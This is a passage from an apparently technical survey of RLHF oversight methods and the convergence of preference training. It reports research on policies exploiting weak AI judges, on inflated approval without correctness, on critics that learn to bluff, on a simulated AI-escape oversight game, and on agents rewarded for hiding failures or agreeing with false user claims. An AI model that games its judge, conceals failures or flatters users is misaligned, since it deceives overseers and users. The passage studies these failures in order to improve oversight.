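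Across the 12 pairs of judge and policy, policies exploited more accurate judges less, with a correlation of −0.69. The correlation with the capability gap was weaker, at −0.30, and could easily be zero. One planned comparison also went against the idea that the gap determines how quickly a policy exploits its judge. The 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger advantage over the 0.5-billion-parameter policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger policy, yet its policy exploited half of the room for error after about 26 steps, compared with 90 for the other pair. Judge quality also varied among models of similar size. Against three judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters from different families, the same policy exploited between 37% and 85% of the room for error.

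These results don't contradict Kenton and colleagues' finding that a weak judge can train a stronger model for a while. Wang's policies were far smaller and had less to gain from 150 steps of training. Even training with the true answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by only 5.4 points and the smaller one's by 2.2, a gain that could be chance. So if the smaller policy doesn't improve when trained with a judge, that is weak evidence against the judge.

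The 12 pairs of judges and policies also do not show that the gap is unimportant when the judge is weaker than the policy, because eleven of the judges were at least as large as their policies and the only smaller one solved the problems about as well as its policy did. Wang calculated the gap by converting the judge's AUC and the policy's accuracy to log-odds, then subtracting the policy's figure from the judge's. With only two policies, the gap and the AUC largely rise and fall together, and Wang concludes that 12 pairs cannot formally separate their effects. A developer choosing a judge would still do better to measure how well each candidate separates right answers from wrong ones on the task than to choose by size.

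### Making the judge answer first

A judge may fail to use knowledge it has. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, using the model's verdicts on its own answers as the reward. The answer format discouraged long reasoning, which kept accuracy low. After training, the judge accepted 94% of answers, up from 72%, though only about 20% were correct. Yet when the same model, acting as a judge, solved the problems itself, it got 93% right.

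The judge made mistakes because the answer it was shown influenced its own calculation. It still accepted 72% of wrong answers in a sample of 128 problems when told to recompute the answer and reject anything doubtful. That rate fell to 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before using the one it was shown.

Zhou explains the size of the fall with a bound. If a judge commits to its own answer independently and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its rate of false acceptance therefore cannot exceed its error rate, which was about 7% here. The actual rate was 72%, so the judge's calculation was not independent. Zhou then trained the policy using the verdicts of a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. This judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Using its verdicts as the reward prevented the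 misleading rise in approval but did not noticeably improve the policy's accuracy.

Adding judges worked much less well. Zhou required judges from three model families to agree before accepting an answer, but after training the judges still jointly accepted an average of 65% of the wrong ones. Each judge responded to how plausible an answer looked, so the same errors tended to fool them all. Training directly against the panel raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 41% to 73%. For a fourth judge not used in training, the share rose from 56% to 85%.

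Having the judge commit to its own answer first stops helping when it can't solve the problem. A judge that solves only 30% of problems will reject about 70% of correct answers, because it accepts an answer only when it matches its own. Zhou saw a related failure on programming problems, after selecting the answer that the judge rated highest from 16 candidates. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, committing first reduced the gap between approval and true quality from 38 points to 23. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, it increased the gap from 59 points to 64. The method also needs a short final answer to compare, so it doesn't directly apply to essays or research plans.

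### Critiques that a judge can check

A judge that can't solve a problem may still be able to confirm an error once someone points it out. For example, a critic can show that a program is faulty by supplying an input that produces the wrong output. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a critic improves a judge's verdicts on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. They compared debate with consultancy, in which the stronger model defends its answer unopposed. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything.

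| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% and 29% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | +1.4 points |
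| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 points |

Gemini 3 Flash solved only an eighth of the puzzles by itself, so a judge can benefit from a critic even on problems it usually can't solve. Two conditions separated the three successes from the two failures: the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims. In the two failures, the judges often summarised the objections without checking them, and they verified answers far less often than they had without a critic.

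In the successful pairs, the judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many correct ones as before. This matters for training because accepting a wrong answer rewards the mistake. The two conditions fit the data, but with only five pairs they remain a hypothesis. Elasky and colleagues later added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) and described the requirement more simply, as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

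In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, although a reply had helped Kenton and colleagues' handicapped judge. But Elasky and colleagues did not train the debaters against the judge. A critic can learn to bluff during such training, which may give a reply more to correct. Having an opponent can also change what a model learns. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used questions about long passages, models trained to debate came to quote more evidence, while models trained to argue unopposed came to quote less and repeat themselves more.

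### Predicting oversight from the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how often a weaker model can successfully supervise a stronger one. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it, and gave each an Elo rating, as in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

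This is the Bradley–Terry model in different units. A player who is 400 points ahead wins 91% of the time.

As a model's general capability increases, its rating at a game goes through three stages. At first the model can't play properly, and small improvements make no difference. Its rating then rises roughly in a straight line, and levels off once the model plays as well as the game allows. How steeply the rating rises depends on the game and the role. In debates over factual questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In a game where one model hid a flaw in a program and another looked for it, general capability helped the model hiding the flaw more than the model looking for it.

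Engels and colleagues also analysed supervision in steps, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Suppose the overseer's role gives it a 1,000-point advantage, but its opponent is 1,000 points more capable. A single step is then an even contest. With two steps of 500 points, the overseer is 500 points ahead in each and wins 95% of the time, so both steps succeed 90% of the time. Six steps raise the overall success rate to 95%, and more than six lower it slightly because every step adds a chance of failure. If the role instead favours the opponent, smaller steps can't remove the overseer's disadvantage, and extra steps only add more chances to fail.

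For a gap of 400 points, the estimated success rates with the best number of steps were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden enemy), 10.0% for the hidden flaw and 9.4% for a simulated escape by an AI. The debate figure is much higher than the others, but a judge who guesses at random in a debate is right 50% of the time.

These percentages apply to simple games played by early-2025 models instructed to act as adversaries. The multi-step calculation also assumes that a model that passes one step can be trusted in the next, and that failures at different steps are unrelated. The measure of general capability was Chatbot Arena ratings, which are based on the kind of human votes that earlier sections showed to favour style. Wang's finding that judges of similar size can differ greatly is another reason to measure a judge's performance on the task directly.

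### Learning beyond a weak teacher

Debate tries to improve the judge's verdicts. Another approach accepts the weak labels and relies on the stronger model to learn what the teacher meant, without its mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this test at OpenAI. They trained a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They then measured how much of the difference between the two models the student had recovered:

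(student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with true labels − weak teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and a strong model trained on true labels 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was a GPT-2-level model. The student had already learned a great deal about these tasks in pretraining, so the labels only had to specify the task.

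The results were much worse for the task closest to RLHF, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people had preferred. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. When the student was far stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned the teacher's errors.

Burns and colleagues improved some results by rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. With the weakest teacher and strongest student, this raised the share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Training a series of increasingly large models, each on the previous one's labels, helped with chess puzzles but not with predicting preferences. In a follow-up, EleutherAI tried several methods and found possible signs of consistent improvement from only one, a version of the confidence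 reward.

Researchers disagree about why a student surpasses its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations: the student can represent more than the teacher, its training discourages extreme solutions more strongly, or training stops before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. The paper then examines simple models in which none of these applies. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes using a model's internal activity to decide which of the teacher's labels to trust. Its review of earlier work reports that there is a persistent performance gap between students trained on weak labels and models trained on true ones, and that confident but wrong labels do the most harm when new examples differ from the training data.

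Burns and colleagues trained students to predict preferences but did not train a policy against those predictions, so their results don't show whether such a student would remain reliable as a judge when a policy is optimised against it. They also caution that future models may imitate human errors more readily than the students in their experiments imitated a small model's errors, because pretraining text contains so much human behaviour.

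### Using AI to help human raters

AI models can also assist human evaluators instead of replacing them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users. Human raters and an AI model with a search engine each judged whether the sentences were accurate, and the researchers compared their verdicts with carefully collected reference labels. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of the human raters.

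The humans did better on the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about, scoring 71.3% to the AI's 60.5%. Giving those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3% when people could also see the AI's search results and selected quotations.

The AI's help was usually less useful when raters saw more of its work. Raters who saw its verdict with its reasoning or confidence did better when the AI was right but worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing raters only the evidence raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and did not detectably lower it on the others. Raters who saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate, did no better than unaided raters.

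People working with an AI assistant may also do no better than the assistant alone. Jain and colleagues note that CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to find errors in code, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform the model on its own. Elasky and colleagues add that AI critics sometimes report problems that don't exist, which gives the human another claim to check.

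Dividing the work by confidence works only while the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy and people are still better than the AI on the cases where its confidence is low. Jain and colleagues tested raters on a fixed set of sentences rather than answers from a policy trained to win their approval. Even on those sentences, the AI's evidence no longer helped raters once practice had raised their unaided accuracy from 75.1% to 82.7%. Seeing its full reasoning, verdict and confidence then made them less accurate than working alone.

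## Does repeated training converge when preferences stay fixed?

Developers often train a model in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates answers, evaluators compare them, and the developer trains the policy on the new labels. The policy can keep changing indefinitely, or it can settle into one that nobody wanted. A proof of convergence rules out only the first failure. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, assume that the evaluator reports the true preferences, and remark that training would otherwise converge to the evaluator's preferences.

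If evaluators' preferences stay fixed, the same share of them, say 80%, prefers A to B in every round. If the reference policy also stays fixed, convergence depends largely on whether a single set of scores can reproduce those preferences.

### When scores fit the preferences

If the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, a set of scores can reproduce the preference rate for every pair of answers. Only one policy matches those scores at a given β, and online DPO, which repeats DPO on freshly labelled answers, moves towards that policy. The choice of pairs then affects how fast training approaches the policy but not which policy it approaches, as long as the comparisons connect all the answers.

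Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, calculated this speed for a simple policy with one adjustable number per answer. As in any DPO training, the policy implies a score for each answer. The error for a pair of answers is the difference between their true rewards minus the difference between their implied scores. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and training starts from the reference policy, so no initial error is larger than 1. The table gives the largest error their theorems allow after each update.

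| Update | Uniform sampling | Mixed sampling, using the policy's own scores | Mixed sampling, using the true scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.588 | 0.611 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.346 | 0.228 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.203 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.120 | 0.0006 | 0.00003 |
| 5 | 0.070 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000000005 |

Uniform sampling, which draws both answers at random from the full set, converges linearly. Each update multiplies the error bound by the same factor, here 0.588, so each further correct digit takes a little over four updates. Mixed sampling converges quadratically, meaning each update roughly squares the error and so doubles the number of correct digits.

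The difference comes from the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve. DPO corrects a policy in proportion to its error in predicting a preference rate, and a given error in the scores changes that rate less when the two answers' scores are far apart. Uniform sampling therefore corrects these pairs too slowly. The mixed sampler compensates by drawing a pair with a score gap of z in proportion to 2 + e^z + e^(−z), which makes pairs one point apart 27% more common than ties. With the right step size, the part of the new error that is proportional to the old error cancels, leaving only a squared term. Nobody knows the true gaps in practice, so the usable version relies on the gaps implied by the current policy.

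These results assume exact gradients, which would take unlimited labels for every pair at every update. Shi and colleagues prove that if random noise of scale 0.001 disturbs each update, mixed sampling reaches a typical error of at most 0.014 after six updates. They give no such guarantee for uniform sampling.

They also adapted the sampler to language models and trained models for three rounds, with a fixed reward model in place of people. On a safety dataset, the final models beat the reference model 80.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% for ordinary on-policy sampling and 73.3% for DPO on answers from the reference policy. On a second set of prompts, the lead over on-policy sampling was only 0.9 points, less than the variation between training runs. Three rounds are too few to distinguish linear from quadratic convergence. The same reward model was used to label the training answers and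 evaluate the final ones, so the test measured progress towards the objective rather than the quality of the answers.

### Answers that nobody compares

Labels can't directly correct the probability a policy assigns to an answer that is never sampled. Suppose the reference policy gives one excellent answer once in ten million times, and every other answer scores one point lower. At β = 20, the best policy would give the excellent answer 98% of the time, but the reference policy has only a 0.1% chance of producing it in its first 10,000 answers. A language model might still learn to favour it from labels on similar answers, but a policy with a separate parameter for each answer cannot.

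Coverage is how well the sampled answers represent those that the target policy would give. Kim and colleagues studied it under the Bradley–Terry model, for policies that depend on a weighted sum of fixed features. Let C measure how badly the reference policy covers the target, and let R be an upper bound on the distance between the two policies' parameters. In the worst case, a method that samples only from the reference policy needs about C/d² labels to reduce the parameter error to d. On-policy DPO needs about log(R/d) rounds, each with a batch of C or R²/d² labels, whichever is larger. With C = 10,000, R = 5 and d = 0.01, and ignoring constants, sampling only from the reference policy takes 100 million labels, and on-policy DPO takes about 1.6 million.

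The first batch still needs about C labels for the policy to learn anything useful. After that, the policy gives good answers more often, so the next batch is more informative and the error shrinks by a constant factor each round. Kim and colleagues suggest collecting more labels early, when coverage is poor, and late, when precision matters. They also designed a sampler that takes half its answers from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution chosen to make the comparisons as informative as possible. In theory, this sampler removes the dependence on C and needs only two rounds, but it requires computing the fixed distribution for every prompt.

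### A game between policies

When preferences form a cycle, no set of scores can reproduce them, and a policy that beats one rival may lose to another. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts how often people would choose one over the other. The training target is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to win as large a share of comparisons as possible. An equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy. A theorem John von Neumann proved in 1928 guarantees that one exists, provided that policies can answer at random.

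In the three-group cycle from earlier, two thirds of people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A policy that always gives A loses to C two thirds of the time. A policy that gives A half the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each, loses to C 54% of the time. Only a policy that gives all three equally often is never beaten more than half the time. Against it, each answer wins 1/2 of comparisons with itself, 2/3 with one of the others and 1/3 with the third, for an overall win rate of (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3) / 3 = 1/2. RLHF, by contrast, leaves any reference policy unchanged in this case.

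In practice, both players also pay the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which makes the equilibrium unique. It satisfies

policy ∝ reference policy × exp(β × win rate against the policy itself)

IPO's solution has the same form, but it uses win rates against a fixed pool of answers. Here the opponent changes with the policy, so the formula can't be applied in a single step.

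The penalty can change which answer comes first. In the earlier 51–49 example, A narrowly beats both B and C, but nobody ranks B last. Without a penalty, the equilibrium always gives A. The next table shows the equilibrium with a penalty when all three answers start equally likely.

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 38% | 28% |
| 10 | 47% | 50% | 3% |
| 100 | 73% | 27% | 0% |

As before, B has a higher win rate than A whenever C makes up more than 2% of the opposing answers. A training run can therefore converge and still favour B, even though A beats B in a direct comparison.

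### One update, step by step

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, is a form of mirror descent, which here means that each update multiplies probabilities instead of adding to them. The algorithm starts by forming an opponent that lies slightly closer to the reference policy than the current policy does:

opponent ∝ policy^(1 − η/β) × reference policy^(η/β)

where η is the step size. It then multiplies each of the opponent's probabilities by exp(η × the answer's win rate against the opponent) and rescales them to add up to 1. The table follows one update in the three-group cycle, with a uniform reference policy, η = 1 and β = 10.

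| Answer | Current policy | Opponent | Win rate against opponent | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.576 | 0.532 | 0.594 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.423 | 0.286 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.115 | 0.545 | 0.120 |

C gains most because it beats A, the most common answer. B's probability moves further from its target of one third, so an update can improve the policy as a whole without improving every probability.

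If the step size shrinks on a suitable schedule, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T updates is at most 8β²/(T + 1). At β = 10, about 8,000 updates guarantee a divergence of at most 0.1 nats. The bound applies to the final policy, so this is last-iterate convergence. With a constant step size η, the bound never falls below about 2ηβ.

### Why plain self-play circles

In plain self-play, the policy competes against itself with no pull towards a reference policy. While A is common, C does well. Once C is common, B does well, and once B is common, A does well again. Near an equal mix of A, B and C, a full cycle takes about 65 updates at η = 1 and leaves the policy about 35% further from that equal mix.

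The distance can't fall in this example. Measured by KL divergence from equal mixing to the policy, it changes at each update by

log(average of exp(η × win rate)) − η/2

where the average is over the policy's own answers. Their average win rate against the policy is exactly one half, and the average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average, so the change is never negative.

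With suitable step sizes, the average of all the policies produced during training approaches the equilibrium. But using that average would mean storing every past model and choosing one at random for each answer, which takes far too much memory for large language models. Munos and colleagues instead averaged the models' parameters, which needs much less storage. However, a network with averaged parameters doesn't generally produce the averaged probabilities, and in their tests these models lost to the best Nash-MD model.

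### How the final model can converge

The KL penalty helps by pulling the policy inwards at every update. In the three-group cycle with a uniform reference policy and η = 1, self-play with a penalty spirals inwards at β = 100. Above about β = 215, the pull is too weak and the policy spirals outwards unless the developer also reduces the step size. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) prove that self-play also converges for policies with shared parameters, such as neural networks, if the penalty is strong enough. They don't know whether this condition is necessary, but self-play with weak penalties did not improve steadily in their small experiments.

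Extragradient methods reduce the circling by basing each update on the result of a trial step. In Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, the algorithm makes a trial update, measures win rates against the trial policy, then uses those win rates to update the original policy. If A is common, the trial policy already contains more C, so the real update starts to favour B sooner than it would in plain self-play. In the three-group cycle, this makes the policy spiral inward instead of outward, even without a penalty, and each circuit brings it about 26% closer to the centre.

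Zhou and colleagues prove linear convergence when there is a penalty: each update multiplies the bound on the distance by 1 − η/β. This is much faster in the long run than Nash-MD's guarantee, but their proof requires η to be less than about 1 / (2 × the number of answers). At β = 10, halving the bound takes about 50 updates with three possible answers and about 14,000 with 1,000. A language model has far more than 1,000 possible answers.

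Proximal-point methods replace one difficult game with a series of easier ones. Each game adds an extra penalty for moving away from the previous game's solution, which makes the total penalty strong enough for self-play to converge. Every game keeps the original reference policy, so the solutions still approach the original equilibrium. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that each game divides the bound on the remaining distance by 1 + h/2, where a larger h means a weaker extra penalty and a harder game. At h = 0.5, ten games reduce the bound to about a tenth, plus a remainder that depends on how accurately the algorithm solves each game.

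### What label noise changes

With a limited number of labels per update, the algorithm has only noisy estimates of win rates, and the guarantee covers only a neighbourhood of the equilibrium. In Zhou and colleagues' bound, noise adds a distance of

4 × β × v × log(3 × number of answers)

where v limits the variance of the estimated win rates. Suppose there are three answers, β is 10, and each win rate comes from 100 comparisons. Then v is at most 0.0025 and the added distance is at most 0.22 nats. Four times as many comparisons would reduce it to 0.055. A larger β increases the added distance, so the settings that follow preferences most closely also need the most labels.

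Tiapkin and colleagues remove this remaining error by using larger batches as training goes on. But in their general result for policies that respond to different prompts, halving the error can take 16 times as many labels.

Flipped labels also change the equilibrium that training converges to, and larger batches don't prevent this. In the game, flipping each label with probability ε is equivalent to multiplying β by 1 − 2ε. With 25% flips, training at β = 10 converges to the equilibrium for β = 5. A developer who knows the flip rate can undo the effect on every pair by raising β, in this case by doubling it. That doesn't work for RLHF or DPO, where the necessary correction differs from pair to pair. Biased flips, such as those that favour long answers, can change how the answers rank, and changing β can't correct that.

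### Exploring the game

Poor coverage can also stop Nash training from reaching its target. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied INPO, which approximates mirror descent by training the policy directly on comparisons of its own answers. They constructed a case in which the number of answers INPO must sample grows exponentially with β. At β = 100, INPO could sample 1.8 billion answers and there would still be at least a 90% chance that none of its policies so far had come close to the equilibrium.

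Their remedy adds a second policy, the explorer. After each round, the algorithm looks for answers on which the current policy differs sharply from some alternative, giving priority to differences that existing comparisons have barely tested. The explorer supplies such answers for the next round. An extra term in the training loss keeps each new policy close to the previous one. With these changes, the number of labels required no longer grows exponentially with β. However, the theoretical version uses batches that grow with the cube of the round number, and it must search every available policy to find the explorer. For language models, Nan and colleagues use an approximation that needs less computation.

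### Experiments on language models

These methods have produced models that AI judges rate as better, but the experiments don't show that the models reached an equilibrium. The experiments compare a handful of trained models with one another, and an untested policy might beat all of them.

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text and had a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, compare the summaries. A model trained only to beat the starting model did so 94% of the time, but it won 16% of comparisons with the best Nash-MD model. This is good evidence for training against an opponent that changes. The Nash-MD model also won 59% of comparisons with the self-play model and 60% with the RLHF model. Munos and colleagues warn that the comparison with RLHF is not a fair test, because the two methods learned from different evaluators.

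Zhou and colleagues used a Gemma model with two billion parameters as the source of true preferences and trained others of the same size. Their extragradient method beat the reference model 77% of the time, compared with about 73% for Nash-MD, and won 53–56% of direct comparisons with Nash-MD. But they chose the best two of ten checkpoints for each method, so the results don't test last-iterate convergence. The theory also requires sampling uniformly from all possible answers. Most of these would be meaningless text, so the researchers sampled from the current policy with extra randomness instead.

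One result has been interpreted as a sign of non-transitive preferences. The MPO method did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference model, yet beat Nash-MD directly. These results don't fit a single Bradley–Terry score for each model, but the majority preferences still form a ranking rather than a cycle. MPO comes first, Nash-MD second and the reference model last, because MPO beat Nash-MD and both beat the reference model.

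In Tiapkin and colleagues' experiments with a four-billion-parameter Gemma model, the proximal-point method won 56% of comparisons with online IPO, a form of self-play, and 53% with online DPO. They used different judges for training and the final comparison, so the method is less likely to have won by exploiting the judge it trained with. Online DPO isn't designed to find an equilibrium, but it won 53% of its comparisons with online IPO. The researchers left out Nash-MD and the extragradient method because they estimated that each configuration would take about 1,000 GPU hours. On small synthetic games, where they could measure the distance from equilibrium, online DPO diverged. The extragradient method, which looks one step ahead, remained unstable when the policy was a neural network.

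Nan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds. At the default settings, INPO had a win rate of 53.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and the exploratory method had 52.0%. With eight times the step size and a quarter of the KL penalty, INPO fell to 30.2%, below the starting model's 34.8%, while the exploratory method rose to 58.3%. The exploratory method was clearly more stable, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the explorer and how much from the term that keeps successive policies close. The training labels came from a reward model that scores each answer, so the preferences couldn't form a cycle. The experiment therefore didn't test how the methods handle cyclic preferences, which are the main reason for using a Nash method.

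### Is an equilibrium a good target?

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* shows that if one answer beats every other by a majority, the equilibrium without a penalty always gives that answer. Otherwise, assuming no exact ties, it mixes at least three answers. A cycle among the other answers doesn't change this. In one example, three of four answers form a cycle, but the equilibrium always gives the fourth because it beats each of them with 51–53% of the vote. The paper proves that under certain models of randomly varying rankings, the chance that any answer beats all the others approaches zero as the number of answers grows. It argues in favor of Nash training because, when no answer beats all the others, the equilibrium would preserve minority preferences, whereas RLHF with a very weak penalty tends to collapse onto one answer.

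This protection for minorities is uneven. In the 51–49 example, A narrowly beats every other answer, so the preferences of 49% of people have no effect on the equilibrium. Mixing also doesn't match answers to the people who want them. In the three-group cycle, everyone gets their first, second and last choices a third of the time each. This is fairer than always giving A, which would leave one group with its last choice every time, but the overall number of first, second and last choices is the same.

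A stronger preference for a response can also reduce its share of the equilibrium mixture. If the majority for A over B rises from 67% to 80% and the other two majorities stay the same, A's share falls from 33% to 26%. C's share rises to 47%, because without more of C the policy would lose to a rival that always gives A.

Most evaluators can prefer an answer to each alternative even when it isn't good. If 60% of evaluators wrongly prefer "Jacob Zuma" to every other answer about South Africa's president, the equilibrium model without a penalty always gives that name. If their preferences among several names form a cycle, the model will give different names at different times. This randomness may be acceptable when people ask for opinions, but not when they ask who holds an office.

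One reply is that reward models have the same limitation, since Bradley–Terry scores have no absolute meaning either. Another is that the equilibrium is tested against every alternative, so if most evaluators prefer an available excellent answer to each alternative, the equilibrium without a penalty will produce that answer. Gölz and colleagues' worst-case results on average utility also favour Nash training over RLHF.

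These replies are weaker when evaluators can't see what matters. In the earlier software-installation example, evaluators would prefer an agent that hides its failures to one that reports them, so Nash training would reinforce hiding them, just as RLHF does.

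## When the model's own outputs shape the next round

Most of the convergence results so far assume a reference policy that never changes. In practice, developers often reset it to the model they have just trained, so the next round's KL penalty keeps the policy close to that model. The same model usually also generates the answers that people compare next. Each round therefore builds on the last, including its mistakes. In this section the evaluators' preferences stay fixed, so any drift comes from the training loop.

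### A formula for repeated rounds

Chen and colleagues describe this loop for IPO with three settings:

- α is how closely the reference policy follows the current model. At α = 0 it is always the original reference policy, and at α = 1 it is the latest model.
- λ is the share of compared answers that come from the current model. The rest come from a fixed source, such as an older model.
- β is the strength of each update, as before.

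Each round changes the policy as follows:

new policy ∝ current policy^α × original reference policy^(1−α) × exp(β × win rate)

Here the win rate is against the mixture of answers that λ defines. The formula assumes unlimited labels and perfect optimisation in every round.

If the policy eventually stops changing, the new and current policies are the same, and the formula rearranges to

final policy ∝ original reference policy × exp(β / (1 − α) × win rate)

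At α = 0.9, the long-run update is therefore ten times as strong as expected from β alone. A developer who takes small steps and keeps moving the reference policy can end up as far from the original model as one who takes a single large step.

### When preferences form a cycle

In the three-group cycle, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Suppose the original reference policy gives all three answers equally often, the current model writes all the compared answers (λ = 1), α is 0.9 and β is 6. The table shows how the formula changes a policy that starts with a mild lean towards A.

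| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 4 | 27% | 18% | 55% |
| 8 | 16% | 59% | 25% |
| 12 | 62% | 23% | 15% |

The policy cycles for the same reason it does in plain self-play. After 12 rounds, A leads again, by more than it did at the start. The model's usual answer depends on when the developer stops training, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Chen and colleagues prove that the equal mix is unstable when

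α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1

where a is the cycle margin, the amount by which each majority exceeds one half (here 1/6). A policy that starts close to the equal mix, but not exactly on it, then oscillates and never settles. The left-hand side is the square of the factor by which a small distance from the equal mix changes each round. In this example it is 1.14, so small distances grow by about 7% per round. The limit of about β = 215 for self-play in the previous section follows from the same formula.

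They also prove that the policy converges from any starting point, whatever the preferences, when

α + (βλ/2) × N < 1

To find N, one puts the preference rates in a matrix and subtracts one half from every entry. N is the norm of the resulting matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. For the three-group cycle, N is √3 × a, or about 0.29. The next table gives the values of βλ at which the two results apply to this cycle.

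| α | Convergence certain below | Oscillation above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.93 | 10.39 |
| 0.5 | 3.46 | 9.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 4.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 1.47 |
| 1 | never | 0 |

At α = 0.9, the theorem guarantees convergence when βλ is below about 0.69, and the policy oscillates when βλ is above about 4.5. Between these values, a policy already near the equal mix will return to it, but neither result covers a policy that starts far away. If the reference policy always follows the latest model (α = 1), the equal mix is unstable however gentle the updates are.

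The convergence guarantee is too conservative to show that training a real language model will converge. N can be as large as half the number of answers minus one half, so with 1,001 possible answers and α = 0.9, the guarantee requires βλ to be below 0.0004. Training may well converge at much higher values. The practical lesson is that a steadier reference policy, gentler updates and more answers from a fixed source all make oscillation less likely.

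### When preferences form a ranking

The same loop can make the model give one answer almost every time even when people's preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose there are only two answers, people prefer A to B 60% of the time, β is 5, and the original reference policy gives both equally often. A's win rate is always 0.1 higher than B's, so its final log-odds are 0.1 × β / (1 − α), or 0.5 / (1 − α).

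| α | A's final log-odds | A's final probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 99.3% |
| 1 | grow without limit | approaches 100% |

With a fixed reference policy, the model roughly matches the 60–40 split. At α = 0.9, the same labels produce a model that almost never gives the answer 40% of people prefer. This outcome is good if A is factually correct and B is an error, bad if the two answers reflect different tastes, and worse if the 60% are mistaken.

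Chen and colleagues prove a general version for strongly transitive preferences, where the answers form a ranking and an answer beats a distant rival at least as often as it beats a nearer one. Preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model have this property. When no two neighbouring answers have identical preference rates, the top answer's probability approaches 100% as βλ/(1 − α) grows. At α = 1 the policy loses all variety. Below 1, the original reference policy keeps some probability, possibly tiny, on the other answers.

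Although λ appears in this theorem, sampling fewer answers from the current model won't necessarily prevent concentration. In the two-answer example, λ has no effect, because A's lead in win rate is the same whatever the mixture contains. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, raising λ while holding β fixed slightly increased the variety of answers. The model can therefore still lose variety even when a fixed source of answers protects against oscillation.

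The loop can also amplify a bias that looks harmless in a single round. Suppose evaluators prefer agreement with a user's false claim 56% of the time, β is 5, and the original model agrees with 20% of such claims. One round raises that share to 25%, and repeated rounds with α = 0.9 raise it to 83%.

Random errors fade unless the reference policy follows the model completely. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that when noisy labels distort a model and the developer uses it as the next reference policy, the distortion enters the next round's objective and may grow. In the two-answer formula, an error that shifts the log-odds in one round is multiplied by α in each later round. At α = 0.9, a little under half of the shift remains after seven rounds. At α = 1, all of the shift remains, and later labels have to outweigh it.

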